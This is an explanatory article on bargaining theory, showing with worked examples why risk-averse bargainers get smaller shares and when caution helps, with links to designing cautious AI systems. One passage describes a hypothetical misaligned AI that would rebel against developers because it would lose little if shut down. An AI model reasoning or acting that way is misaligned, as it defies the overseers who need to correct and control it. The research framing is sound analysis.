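# Brinkmanship and the bargaining disadvantage of cautious agents facing reckless ones

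## Background: bargaining, threats and three kinds of caution

Brinkmanship is the practice of pressing an opponent by deliberately raising the chance of a disaster that neither side fully controls. It is a topic in bargaining theory, the part of economics and game theory about how two parties divide something when both would lose by failing to agree. In much of that theory, the party that fears failure more tends to come off worse. Economists first developed the idea for disputes between unions and employers, and strategists later applied it to nuclear crises. It has recently become a practical concern for researchers who want to build deliberately cautious AI systems.

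Suppose two states, a defender and an attacker, both claim a port. Holding it is worth 10 to either. A fight would leave the defender at −100 and the attacker at −20. Each side can hold firm or yield, and if both yield, they share the port. Game theorists show such a situation in a payoff matrix, a table with one player's options in the rows, the other's in the columns, and the result for each player in the cells. Here the defender's number comes first.

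| | Attacker holds firm | Attacker yields |
|---|---|---|
| Defender holds firm | −100, −20 | 10, 0 |
| Defender yields | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

If the attacker demands the whole port, giving in leaves the defender with 0. Refusing brings either the port or a fight, and if *p* is the chance of a fight, refusing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*. That is above 0 only while *p* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. The same calculation for the attacker, with −20 in place of −100, gives a limit of 1/3. So when the risk of a fight is between about 9 and 33 percent, the attacker will accept it and the defender will not. The defender is the cautious agent, meaning one that gives up more than its opponent would to avoid a bad outcome, whatever its reason. The attacker is the reckless agent, meaning one that accepts a higher chance of disaster than its opponent does.

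### Utility, equilibrium and disagreement

The numbers in the table are utilities. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, describes a Mr. Smith who will get a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin. If the Buick has a utility of 6 for Smith and the Cadillac 10 (invented figures), the toss has an expected utility of 8.

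Each agent's utility scale is arbitrary, because adding a constant to all of its utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes none of its choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. Utilities can therefore be compared meaningfully only within each side. For the defender, a fight is ten times as bad as the port is good, while for the attacker it is only twice as bad. To "mind the fight less" is to mind it less relative to the prize. The values of −100 and −20 do not mean that the defender would suffer five times as much as the attacker.

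An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. In expected utility theory, an agent is risk-averse in money exactly when its utility function for money is concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) includes a choice between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If an agent's utility is the square root of the amount it receives, the $40 has a utility of about 6.3 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5. The agent therefore takes the $40, although the gamble pays $50 on average, and it would prefer any sure amount above $25 to the gamble.

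A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The port dispute has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice. Either the defender holds firm and the attacker yields, or the other way round. The matrix does not determine which of these the players will reach, and most of the theory of threats is about what leads them to one or the other.

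The disagreement point is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter, and each keeps his own belongings if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. Here, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, for a product of 56.

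### Threats and credibility

A threat is a declared intention to harm the other side if it does not comply. It is credible if the target expects the threatener to carry it out after a refusal. In the port example, if the defender refuses and clearly will not give in, the attacker must choose between backing down, with a payoff of 0, and war, with a payoff of −20, so it would back down. Disliking war less than the defender does is therefore not enough to make the attacker's threat credible. The attacker needs something else, such as a way to commit itself to carrying out the threat or a defender who is unsure what it will do.

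NATO had the same trouble during the Cold War. Under its doctrine of massive retaliation, it threatened to answer an invasion of Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet homeland. The United States had good reason to make this threat but very little reason to carry it out once deterrence had failed. Slantchev's *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (2005) recounts that the French doubted the United States would risk a general nuclear war for the sake of Paris, and eventually built nuclear weapons of their own.

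### Why coercion needs a shared fear

Threats of this kind do not work in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's equal loss, because no outcome is bad for both players. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value that each player can secure on average against any opponent, if the players can randomize. A cautious player who aims for the best guaranteed result therefore gives up nothing against a competent rival. If a contest can end only in a win or a loss, the curvature of a player's utility function also makes no difference, because timid and bold players both maximize their chance of winning.

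Few real conflicts fit that description. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) treats pure conflict as a special case that would include a war of extermination but not most other wars. Two drivers who meet at a crossing disagree about who should go first, but neither wants a collision, and a collision is often all that either can threaten. The parties may share such an interest only because the same outcome would hurt them both, even if their values differ. Both also need something to gain from compliance. An attacker bent on destroying the defender whatever happens has nothing to offer in return for the port, so the defender has no reason to hand it over.

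The idea that a single conflict can be non-zero-sum throughout is less obvious than it sounds. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former defense minister in Britain's Labour government who was then writing a book on disarmament. Until he read Schelling, Strachey knew that enemies could have common interests but thought those interests were separate from their conflict.

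### Three kinds of caution

People call an agent cautious, or risk-averse, for largely unrelated reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives an example. One person loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys the first several cups equally, but would need a very large upside before giving up a guaranteed minimum. If offered either one cup for sure or a coin flip between none and two, both take the one cup.

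The first drinker has diminishing marginal utility. A second cup is worth little to them, so the flip is a poor deal even on an ordinary weighted average. A concave utility function describes this kind of caution. Forethought wants developers to train it into AI systems, and Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) have already tried this on language models in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*.

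The other drinker puts extra weight on bad outcomes. One way to write this down is risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble that yields the better of two outcomes with probability *p*, its value is

u(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where *r* is a function that turns probabilities into decision weights. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance counts as only a quarter, and the coin flip is worth half a cup to someone who values both cups equally. At the far end lies maximin, the rule of picking whichever option has the best worst case.

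A suitable *r* can produce preferences that no utility function, concave or otherwise, can produce under expected utility theory. For example, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million.

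If the defender of the port has the weighting *r*(*p*) = *p*² and the same payoffs as before, the highest risk of war it will accept rather than concede drops from about 9 percent to under 5. A defender that follows maximin concedes at any risk of war, because war is always the worst case if it refuses, so an opponent can make it concede with risks so small that an expected utility maximizer with the same payoffs would ignore them.

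Limits on what an agent may do are a different matter again, because they concern its conduct and not its attitude to gambles. Early work on AI safety produced several proposals of this type. The formula in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) is

*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* measures success at a task such as filtering spam, *R* measures the size of the agent's effects on the world, and *μ* sets how much those effects count. The task score has an upper bound and the penalty has none, so no amount of success can pay for an unlimited impact. With *μ* = 2, a plan that scores 10 on the task with an impact of 1 is worth 8, and one that scores 10 with an impact of 6 is worth −2, less than doing nothing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also raised the possibility of giving an agent a fixed "budget" of impact.

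An agent of this type would not necessarily give way to threats. It might decline to fight over the port, even if it were sure to win, because a war is a large effect. But its response depends on a detail of how *R* is defined. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned that an agent penalized for any change to its environment would resist changes that other agents cause, and such an agent might defend the port stubbornly. If *R* penalizes only changes that the agent itself causes, the agent has no such motive and may well stand aside.

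Observed choices often don't reveal which kind of caution produced them. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between sure payments and even-odds gambles. They found that most of the 2026 frontier models were close to risk-neutral, though Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 were more risk-averse. They did not try to separate a model's attitude to risk from the marginal utility it assigns to the payoffs, although that distinction would be the most useful one for predicting how a model would respond to blackmail.

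The results on bargaining and threats also depend on the kind of caution involved. The theorem that a more risk-averse bargainer gets a smaller share applies to agents with concave utility functions. It does not automatically extend to an agent that overweights disasters, and it does not directly apply to one that is merely forbidden to do certain things.

### Three sources of recklessness

Recklessness also takes different forms. An attacker may see the same possible losses as anyone else but tolerate the risk, either because its utility function is less concave or even convex, or because it gives bad outcomes less weight.

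The attacker may instead have little to lose. Suppose that backing down would topple its government, so that retreat is worth −15 to it instead of 0, while war is still worth −20. The highest risk of war it will accept for the port then rises from 33 percent to 83 percent, even though its attitude to risk has not changed. Forethought describes a misaligned AI in a similar position. If developers would shut it down or modify it as soon as it pursued its own goals openly, it would lose almost nothing by rebelling and failing. Conversely, a defender that guards a large population may yield early because it has so much at stake, without being risk-averse in any technical sense.

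The attacker may instead be unable to respond normally to danger, because it has bound itself or is irrational. An army that has burned the bridges behind it cannot retreat, even if its generals now want to. Someone who cannot understand a threat, or cannot control their own behavior, is equally hard to deter. Schelling argued that this can be an advantage.

These cases call for different responses. Giving an attacker a better fallback may calm it if it has little to lose, but would have no effect if it has already given up its ability to back down.

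### From Zeuthen to Schelling

The calculation made for the port goes back to the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen's *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare* (1930). In Zeuthen's account, each bargainer works out the highest probability of breakdown it would accept rather than take the other's current offer, and the one with the lower figure makes the next concession. The defender's figure is 9 percent and the other side's is 33 percent, so under this rule the defender concedes next.

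Nash approached the problem differently, using the theory of utility that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944. He listed conditions that a reasonable settlement between two fully informed and equally skilled bargainers should meet, and showed that only the product rule meets them all. He named Cournot and Bowley among his predecessors but not Zeuthen. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, showed that Zeuthen's and Nash's theories lead to the same division. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reached a related result with a model in which each player chooses how tough to be. Toughness raises the risk of a breakdown, and the more risk-averse player again ends up with less.

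Nash's 1950 paper left out threats, since it assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without consent. By the end of the decade, threats were the main concern of a group of American strategists. In March 1959 Daniel Ellsberg gave a series of public lectures in Boston on "The Art of Coercion", including one on blackmail and another on the political uses of madness. Schelling, whose book came out the following year, thought game theory too abstract to have helped much with deterrence. He asked how a party can make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the party itself. One of his answers, in the chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", was to threaten a risk of disaster rather than the disaster itself.

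## Why a more risk-averse bargainer gets a smaller share

In Nash's model, the two bargainers are evenly matched and make no threats, but the more risk-averse one still gets less. Nash's 1950 paper does not discuss this, and economists did not prove it in general until nearly thirty years later.

### The conditions behind the product rule

Nash describes a negotiation by the set of utility pairs the two sides could reach by agreeing. He sets both utility scales so that disagreement is worth zero, and he lets the parties agree on lotteries. If one deal would give them utilities of (4, 0) and another (0, 4), a coin toss between the two gives (2, 2), and other odds give the other points on the line between them. Allowing lotteries therefore makes the set convex.

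Two reasonable people choosing a deal from the set should meet four conditions. They should not choose one deal if another would be better for both (efficiency). If swapping the players would leave the set unchanged, they should get equal utility (symmetry). Doubling all of one player's utilities should not change the deal, because utility scales are arbitrary (invariance). And if they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they should still choose it when some of the other deals become unavailable (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

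Only the product rule meets all four conditions. In symbols, the parties maximize

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the utilities of disagreement.

The proof starts with the deal that has the highest product and rescales both utility functions so that this deal is worth 1 to each side. No available deal can then give the two sides more than 2 in total. If one gave (2, 0.5), for example, a lottery with a 10 percent chance of that deal and a 90 percent chance of the original would be worth (1.1, 0.95), and its product of 1.045 would exceed the maximum of 1. The set of available deals therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line where the utilities add up to 2. In that larger set, (1, 1) is the only deal that satisfies efficiency and symmetry. The original set is part of the larger one and includes (1, 1), so by the last condition the parties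 choose (1, 1) from it too.

When both sides value money linearly, the rule gives each the same monetary profit. If either side's utility function is curved, the split is usually unequal.

### The theorem

Yakar Kannai (1977), Alvin Roth (1979), and Richard Kihlstrom, Roth and David Schmeidler (1981) worked out how the curvature of a player's utility function affects the division. If two players bargain over riskless outcomes, such as sums of money, and one is replaced by a more risk-averse player, whose utility function is a concave transformation of the original player's, the opponent's share goes up. The effect can reverse when the agreements are themselves gambles. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, count the theorem among the most frequently quoted results in the bargaining literature.

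They also find it puzzling, because the new player ranks every sure sum as the old one did and differs only in choices among gambles, yet the settlement involves no gamble. Roth attributed the result to what he called strategic risk, meaning that neither bargainer knows what the other will do, so each must allow for the possibility that the talks will fail. Volij and Winter reply that no probability of failure appears in Nash's model. Rasmusen similarly complains that "risk aversion" here is only a name for the shape of the utility function. This criticism of the 1950 model is fair, but it applies less to later models in which the talks can collapse.

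### Fear of ruin

The most intuitive account of the theorem uses a quantity called fear of ruin, which *Power and Taxes* (Kurz and Aumann, 1977) introduced. If ruin has a utility of zero, an agent's fear of ruin is its utility divided by its marginal utility, *u*/*u*′.

*Fear of Ruin* (Foncel and Treich, 2005) explains the ratio *u*(*w*)/*u*′(*w*) in terms of insurance. An agent with wealth *w* and a small probability *p* of losing it all would pay about *p* times this ratio to remove the danger. For a risk-neutral agent the ratio is *w*, so with $100 at stake and a 1 percent chance of ruin it would pay $1. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth has a ratio of 2*w* and would pay about $2. The numerator is the utility the agent stands to lose, and the denominator is the utility of the last dollar of the premium, which is comparatively small for a risk-averse agent.

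A bargainer with an offer on the table is in a similar position, with the offer as its wealth and a breakdown of the talks as its ruin. Suppose it asks for one dollar more, and the request has a probability *p* of ending the talks. It gains about *u*′ if the request succeeds and loses *u* if the talks end, so asking makes sense only when *p* is below roughly *u*′/*u*. This ratio, the inverse of fear of ruin, is the bargainer's boldness. With $50 on offer, a risk-neutral bargainer would accept a risk of up to about 2 percent for the extra dollar, and a square-root bargainer only about 1 percent.

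An equal split of $100 between these two is therefore unstable, because one of them is readier to push. As money moves toward the bolder side, that side has more to lose and its fear of ruin grows. The cautious side has less to lose and its fear shrinks. The two pressures balance when the fears are equal, and this is also what the product rule requires. If the pie is *w* and the first player gets *x*, the product is *u*₁(*x*) × *u*₂(*w* − *x*). Setting its derivative to zero gives

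*u*₁′(*x*) *u*₂(*w* − *x*) = *u*₁(*x*) *u*₂′(*w* − *x*),

or, after dividing through,

*u*₁(*x*)/*u*₁′(*x*) = *u*₂(*w* − *x*)/*u*₂′(*w* − *x*).

The theorem follows in a few lines. Let the more risk-averse player have the utility function *v* = *T*(*u*), where *T* is increasing and concave and *T*(0) = 0. At any point on a concave curve that starts at the origin, the tangent is no steeper than the straight line from the origin to that point, so *T*′(*u*) ≤ *T*(*u*)/*u*. It follows that

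*v*/*v*′ = *T*(*u*)/[*T*′(*u*) *u*′] ≥ *u*/*u*′.

The new, more risk-averse player has at least as much fear of ruin as the old one at every level of wealth. At the old settlement, its fear of ruin now exceeds the opponent's, so its share must fall until the two players' fears of ruin are equal again.

The converse does not hold. Foncel and Treich show that one agent can fear ruin more than another at every level of wealth and yet be less risk-averse over part of the range. So the theorem is about how a player feels about losing what it has, which is narrower than risk aversion in general. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, make this more precise. Suppose a player would get $50 from a particular opponent. A replacement for that player would get less if it were more averse to gambles among outcomes between breakdown and $50. Its attitude to gambles among outcomes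 above $50 makes no difference.

### Two worked examples

In both examples the opponent is risk-neutral, and both sides get nothing if they disagree.

Start with a pie of size 1 and a cautious player with the utility function *u* = *x*^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The smaller *a* is, the more risk-averse the player. The product is *x*^*a* × (1 − *x*), and the first-order condition is

*a* *x*^(*a*−1) (1 − *x*) = *x*^*a*.

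Dividing by *a* *x*^(*a*−1) gives 1 − *x* = *x*/*a*, which puts the opponent's fear of ruin on the left and the cautious player's on the right. The solution is

*x* = *a*/(1 + *a*).

With *a* = 1, both players are risk-neutral and each gets half. With *a* = 0.5, the cautious player has a square-root utility function and gets one third. With *a* = 0.1, it gets one eleventh. These fractions are the same whether the pie is $10 or $10 million.

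This result does not depend on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the most disputed of Nash's conditions. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced that condition with another in 1975, and in their solution each side gets the same fraction of the highest utility it could get. The square-root player's share is then the solution of √*x* = 1 − *x*, about 38 percent, which is more than a third but still well short of half. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved their theorem for this solution as well.

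The other example uses a function that some researchers have proposed to train into AI systems, *u* = 1 − e^(−0.01*x*), with *x* in dollars. Its marginal utility is 0.01e^(−0.01*x*), so its fear of ruin is 100(e^(0.01*x*) − 1). For a pie of *W* dollars the first-order condition is

100(e^(0.01*x*) − 1) = *W* − *x*.

This has no tidy solution, but a calculator gives the following shares.

| Pie | Cautious side gets | Share of the pie |
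|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.94 | 49% |
| $100 | $44 | 44% |
| $1,000 | $218 | 22% |
| $10,000 | $457 | 4.6% |
| $100,000 | $690 | 0.7% |
| $1,000,000 | $921 | 0.09% |

The risk-averse player does almost as well as a risk-neutral one when the stakes are low, but gets almost none of the amount being divided when they are high. Once that amount is large, making it ten times larger adds only about $230 to the player's share.

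This happens because the player's utility approaches 1 but never reaches it, however much money the player receives. At $921, utility is already about 0.9999, so more money would add almost nothing, while losing the $921 would remove nearly all the utility the player could ever have. The player would pay about $69 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the $921, whereas a risk-neutral player would pay nine cents. An opponent who understands this can demand almost the whole million, since the cautious player will not take even a tiny risk to get more.

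So two risk-averse players can make similar choices over small sums but fare quite differently in a large negotiation, because their fear of ruin grows at different rates as the amount on offer increases. The square-root player's fear of ruin grows in proportion to that amount, while the other player's grows exponentially.

The more risk-averse side's share also depends on how the parties organize the talks. In *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More*, the parties divide a sum in several rounds and keep what they agreed in earlier rounds if a later one fails. Bargaining in rounds can increase the more risk-averse side's share, though never to more than half. If the square-root player bargains over $100 all at once, it gets $33. If the parties first divide $50 by Nash's rule and then the other $50, the player gets about $17 in the first round and $23 in the second, or $39 in all after rounding.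 It does better in the second round because a breakdown would no longer leave it with nothing.

The utility function in all these formulas belongs to whoever does the negotiating, which gives a cautious party a reason to send someone bolder.

### Who concedes next

Nash's conditions describe the settlement and say nothing about how the parties get there. Zeuthen's rule, under which the side with the lower limit on acceptable risk concedes next, does describe a process. A side reaches its limit at the risk of breakdown *p* where holding out, worth (1 − *p*) × *u*(demand), is no better than giving in, worth *u*(offer). That gives

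*p* = 1 − *u*(offer)/*u*(demand).

Suppose the square-root player and its risk-neutral opponent are dividing $100. The cautious player demands $50, and the opponent offers it $25. The cautious player's limit is 1 − 5/7.07, or 29 percent. The opponent demands $75 and has an offer of $50, so its limit is 1 − 50/75, or 33 percent. The cautious player has the lower limit, so it concedes by lowering its demand to $40. The limits are now 21 percent for the cautious player and 20 percent for the opponent, so the opponent concedes next.

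These steps lead toward Nash's solution because of a simple piece of algebra. Call the players' demands *A* and *B*. Player 1's limit is lower than player 2's when

*u*₁(*B*)/*u*₁(*A*) > *u*₂(*A*)/*u*₂(*B*),

which is the same as saying that *u*₁(*B*) *u*₂(*B*) is greater than *u*₁(*A*) *u*₂(*A*). In other words, the side whose proposal has the smaller product has to move. In the example, the proposals had products of 354 and 375, and the concession to $40 raised the smaller one to 379. The climb can stop only at the highest product available, about 385, where the cautious player gets $33.33. Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, credits Harsanyi with this proof, which depended on first restating Zeuthen's theory in modern utility terms.

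The weak point is the rule that the side with the lower limit gives way. That side might instead hold out in the hope that the other will concede. Harsanyi assumed that both parties follow the same rules of behavior, either because they are rational in the same way or because the same psychological laws govern them. That assumption makes the rule plausible, but it does not show that conceding is in a player's own interest.

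Ariel Rubinstein, Zvi Safra and William Thomson restated Nash's solution in 1992 in terms of demands backed by risk. Suppose the same two players are about to split the $100 equally, but the bolder one demands $60 and threatens to take steps that have a 12 percent chance of ending the talks. It is willing to take that risk because an 88 percent chance of $60 is worth $52.80 to it, more than the $50 it would get from an equal split. If the cautious player insists on $50, its expected utility is 0.88 × √50, or 6.22. It gets √40, or 6.32, from accepting $40, so it gives in.

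Now suppose the cautious player is down to $33.33, and the opponent demands $75 instead of $66.67, with a 5 percent risk of breakdown. The opponent would again be willing to run the risk. But this time the cautious player refuses, because insisting on its share gives it an expected utility of 5.49, while accepting $25 gives it only 5.00. The Nash solution is the only division at which a player does better by refusing every such demand. The cautious player eventually stops conceding because it has less to lose by refusing as its share shrinks.

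### Offers, counteroffers and breakdown

Rubinstein had already derived the settlement from each player's own interest in 1982. In his model, one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. After each rejection the roles switch, potentially forever. In a variant that Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky published in 1986, every rejection carries a fixed chance that the talks end for good and both sides get nothing.

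To see how this works, let *s* be the chance that the talks survive a rejection, and let the players be the square-root player and its risk-neutral opponent, with a pie of 1. Say the cautious player gets *x* when its own proposal goes through and *y* when the opponent's does. Neither will offer more than it must, so each proposal leaves the responder just indifferent between accepting it and waiting to make a counteroffer:

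√*y* = *s*√*x* and 1 − *x* = *s*(1 − *y*).

The first equation gives *y* = *s*²*x*. Putting that into the second gives

*x* = 1/(1 + *s* + *s*²).

If each rejection has a 10 percent chance of ending the talks, the cautious player gets 36.9 percent of the pie when it proposes first and 29.9 percent when the opponent does. With a 1 percent chance, the figures are 33.7 and 33.0 percent. As the chance shrinks toward zero, the advantage of going first disappears and both figures approach one third, the player's share in Nash's solution.

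In this model the responder accepts the first proposal, so the talks never fail. The possibility of failure still determines the terms, because each player compares an offer with what would happen if it refused. Roth's strategic risk is now part of the model, and Volij and Winter's criticism of Nash's framework is much weaker here.

In Rubinstein's original game, negotiations cannot break down. Delay hurts the players only because they are impatient, and the more impatient one gets less. If one player's discount rate is twice the other's and both value money linearly, its share is one third when offers follow each other quickly. Risk aversion can have the same effect as impatience. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* (Kohlscheen and O'Connell, 2008) derives formulas for a broad family of utility functions, although it also finds a case in which risk aversion raises a player's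 share. For two equally patient players, one risk-neutral and one with square-root utility, the formula also gives the cautious player one third. If a delay reduces both players' utility by 1 percent, the risk-neutral player would give up 1 percent of its money to avoid it, and the square-root player would give up about 2 percent.

In Rasmusen's toughness model, the two sides choose once, simultaneously, how tough to be, and talks sometimes break down. In the main example, each side's share of the pie equals its share of the total toughness, and the chance of breakdown is the total divided by 12. Two nearly risk-neutral players each choose a toughness of 3, so each has a 50 percent chance of getting half the pie.

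In the next case, a strongly risk-averse player replaces one of them. This player's utility function has the same exponential form as in the second worked example, but with a coefficient of 5 on a pie of size 1. The cautious player chooses a toughness of 1.64, and its opponent lowers its own toughness slightly, to 2.79. The cautious player's share and the chance of breakdown both fall to 37 percent. Nash's product rule would give the same player only 30 percent, so the player gets a somewhat larger share when both sides create the risk of breakdown.

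In the model, two cautious players do better on average than two bold ones. If both players are this cautious, each chooses a toughness of 1.10, and the chance of breakdown drops to 18 percent. Each then gets an average of about 41 percent of the pie, counting the times when the talks fail. The two bold, nearly risk-neutral players average 25 percent each. But when a cautious player meets a bold one, the cautious player averages about 23 percent and the bold one about 40.

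In all of these models, a more risk-averse player gets a smaller share, and several give exactly the same number. This is good evidence that the disadvantage does not depend on Nash's particular axioms. But the models all make the strong assumptions that players maximize expected utility and that each knows how cautious the other is. In the million-dollar example, the opponent can take all but $921 only because it knows the cautious player will accept so little.

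### Evidence from the laboratory

The theory predicts that risk aversion hurts a bargainer in ordinary negotiations, but not when the possible agreements are lotteries that might leave a player worse off than no deal at all. *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1985; journal version 1988) reported three experiments designed to test both predictions. Testing both helps separate the effect of risk aversion from that of meekness or poor negotiating skill, which one would expect to hurt a bargainer in both kinds of negotiation.

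The results modestly supported the theory. Murnighan and colleagues judged that, for the sums involved, focal points could matter more than risk aversion. A focal point is an outcome that stands out, such as an even split, so that each side expects the other to expect it. Someone who might have pushed a timid partner down to 45 percent may not try, because 50–50 is the obvious split to agree on.

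How much a modest effect counts against the theory depends on which utility function people have. The square-root function predicts that the cautious side gets a third of the pie at any stake, which over $10 is $1.67 less than an even split. A gap that large would be easy to detect. The exponential function in the table predicts a loss of six cents, which people's tendency to settle on round numbers would easily hide. Small effects at small stakes are therefore evidence against strong curvature over small sums, but they don't show what happens when a breakdown would be catastrophic.

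Other laboratory studies have generally found that risk aversion lowers a bargainer's share, though the effect is sometimes weak, and explicit costs of disagreement can outweigh it. *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) reports an experiment in which two people negotiated a fixed payment to one of them, and the other, the residual claimant, kept whatever remained of a pie whose size was random. The residual claimants extracted a premium for bearing this risk. This does not contradict the theorem, because the experiment varied how much risk a deal contained, whereas the theorem compares players with different attitudes to risk. A bargainer who must bear a risk if the deal goes through can cite it as a reason for better terms, but fear that the deal will fall through provides no such argument, and an opponent who detects that fear can ask for more.

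## When greater caution costs nothing or even helps

The theorem that a more risk-averse bargainer gets less applies only when the deal carries no risk, the caution comes from a concave utility function, each side knows the other's preferences, and the parties settle everything at once. Economists have dropped each of these conditions and found that caution can then be harmless or even useful.

### When the agreement is the gamble

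Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, dropped the assumption that the deal is riskless. If an agreement might leave a player worse off than no agreement, a more risk-averse player must get better terms to sign.

Suppose two players have $25 each. By pooling their money they can buy a prize worth $100, which they cannot divide, so they will hold a lottery for it and are bargaining over the odds. The loser ends up with nothing, which is worse than keeping the $25. Two risk-neutral players would agree on even odds. Now let one of them have a square-root utility function. Its $25 has a utility of 5 and the prize a utility of 10, so a probability *p* of winning brings a gain of 10*p* − 5. The risk-neutral opponent gains 100(1 − *p*) − 25, or 75 − 100*p*. Nash's rule maximizes

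(10*p* − 5) × (75 − 100*p*),

which is zero at *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.75 and largest halfway between them. The cautious player gets a 62.5 percent chance of winning.

Small changes to the example remove the advantage. If the players could sell the prize and divide the $100 in cash, neither would have to gamble, and the cautious player would get about $48. If the prize cost them nothing and they started with no money, losing the lottery would be no worse than failing to agree, so they would settle on even odds however cautious either was. Roth and Rothblum worked out when risk aversion is an advantage, a disadvantage or irrelevant under Nash's solution, for games in which the disagreement outcome is certain.

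Extreme caution can also prevent a deal. If the cautious player's utility function is *x*^0.2, it values its $25 at about 76 percent of the prize, so it needs at least a 76 percent chance of winning to enter the lottery. The opponent needs at least a 25 percent chance. Together these exceed 100 percent, so no odds satisfy both players and each keeps its $25.

Insurance is the opposite case, because the owner faces the gamble if the two sides fail to agree. Suppose someone who owns $100 and has an even chance of losing it all is negotiating with a risk-neutral insurer. A fair contract would guarantee the owner $50. If the owner has square-root utility, going uninsured is worth only as much as a sure $25, and Nash's rule guarantees the owner about $37. The insurer keeps the other $13 on average. Li, Sun and colleagues show in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty* that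 a more risk-averse client is better for the insurer even if the insurer is risk-averse too.

Greater caution always weakens a player's bargaining power, but it also changes how much the two sides can gain by agreeing. When a client negotiates insurance, the gain grows because going uninsured looks worse to a more cautious client. If the deal is risky and the player's fallback is safe, the gain shrinks, and the opponent loses overall if it shrinks enough. In employment contracts, a more risk-averse worker can leave the employer better or worse off, because the worker needs more compensation for pay that depends on results but also bargains less hard. Li and colleagues find that the employer benefits overall if the work is predictable enough.

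Most threats resemble the insurance case because refusing is riskier than giving in. Roth and Rothblum's exception would help the defender of a disputed port only if conceding were also risky, for example because the attacker might use the port to invade the rest of the country. A more cautious defender might then insist on stronger guarantees before handing over the port.

### An uncertain pie

In *Prudence in Bargaining*, White varied the riskiness of the deal but not the player's attitude to risk. A risk-averse player typically receives more when its payoff from the agreement becomes risky, and can even be better off than if the payoff were certain.

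Suppose a player with square-root utility is the residual claimant and pays a fixed amount to a risk-neutral player. If the pie is €20 for certain, Nash's rule has the claimant pay €13.33 and keep €6.67. If the pie is equally likely to be €12 or €28, the payment falls to €10.45, and the claimant keeps €9.55 on average. The claimant values that gamble as much as a sure €7.39, so it is better off with the risk than with the certain €6.67.

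The reason is that the claimant keeps only about €1.55 if the pie turns out small, so another euro would be very valuable to it in that case. This possibility raises the average value of an extra euro and makes the claimant readier to hold out for one. People who save more when their future income is uncertain do so for the same reason, which economists call prudence.

For any given pie, though, a cautious claimant still does worse than a risk-neutral one. The risk-neutral claimant would keep €10 on average from either pie. The risk narrows the gap between them from €3.33 to €0.45.

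The laboratory evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Embrey and colleagues, residual claimants earned a premium for the risk, but the less risk-averse among them benefited most, the opposite of what White's theory predicts. Perhaps the other side could not see how cautious a particular claimant was, and so paid enough to compensate an average one. Talks also failed more often with the riskiest pie, in nearly 20 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent with the certain one.

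### Caution about probabilities

Volij and Winter replaced expected utility with Menahem Yaari's 1987 "dual theory", in which an agent values each additional dollar equally but weights probabilities, as the second coffee drinker did. The agent values a chance *p* of winning a dollar at *r*(*p*) dollars, where *r*(*p*) might be *p*² for a risk-averse agent and √*p* for a risk lover.

If both players are risk-averse in this sense, Nash's rule gives each half of the money, however cautious either is. Neither wants a lottery, and they value sure sums in the same way, so their probability weights don't affect the split.

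Two risk lovers would rather gamble for the whole dollar than divide it, and the more risk-averse of the two does better. In the limiting case, one player is risk-neutral and the other weights its probability of winning, *p*, by √*p*. The Nash product is √*p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 1/3, so the risk lover wins the dollar one time in three and its more cautious opponent wins two times in three. A player with square-root utility also gets one third when it divides money with a risk-neutral opponent. The algebra is the same, but a square-root curve applied to money describes the more cautious player, while the same curve applied to probabilities describes the bolder one.

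The equal split between cautious players depends on why the players want to settle quickly. Under expected utility, the impatience and breakdown versions of Rubinstein's game give the same results, but Volij and Winter show that the results differ under the dual theory. If the players are impatient, a change in a cautious player's risk aversion has no effect, but if the talks can break down, greater risk aversion lowers that player's share, as in the original theorem.

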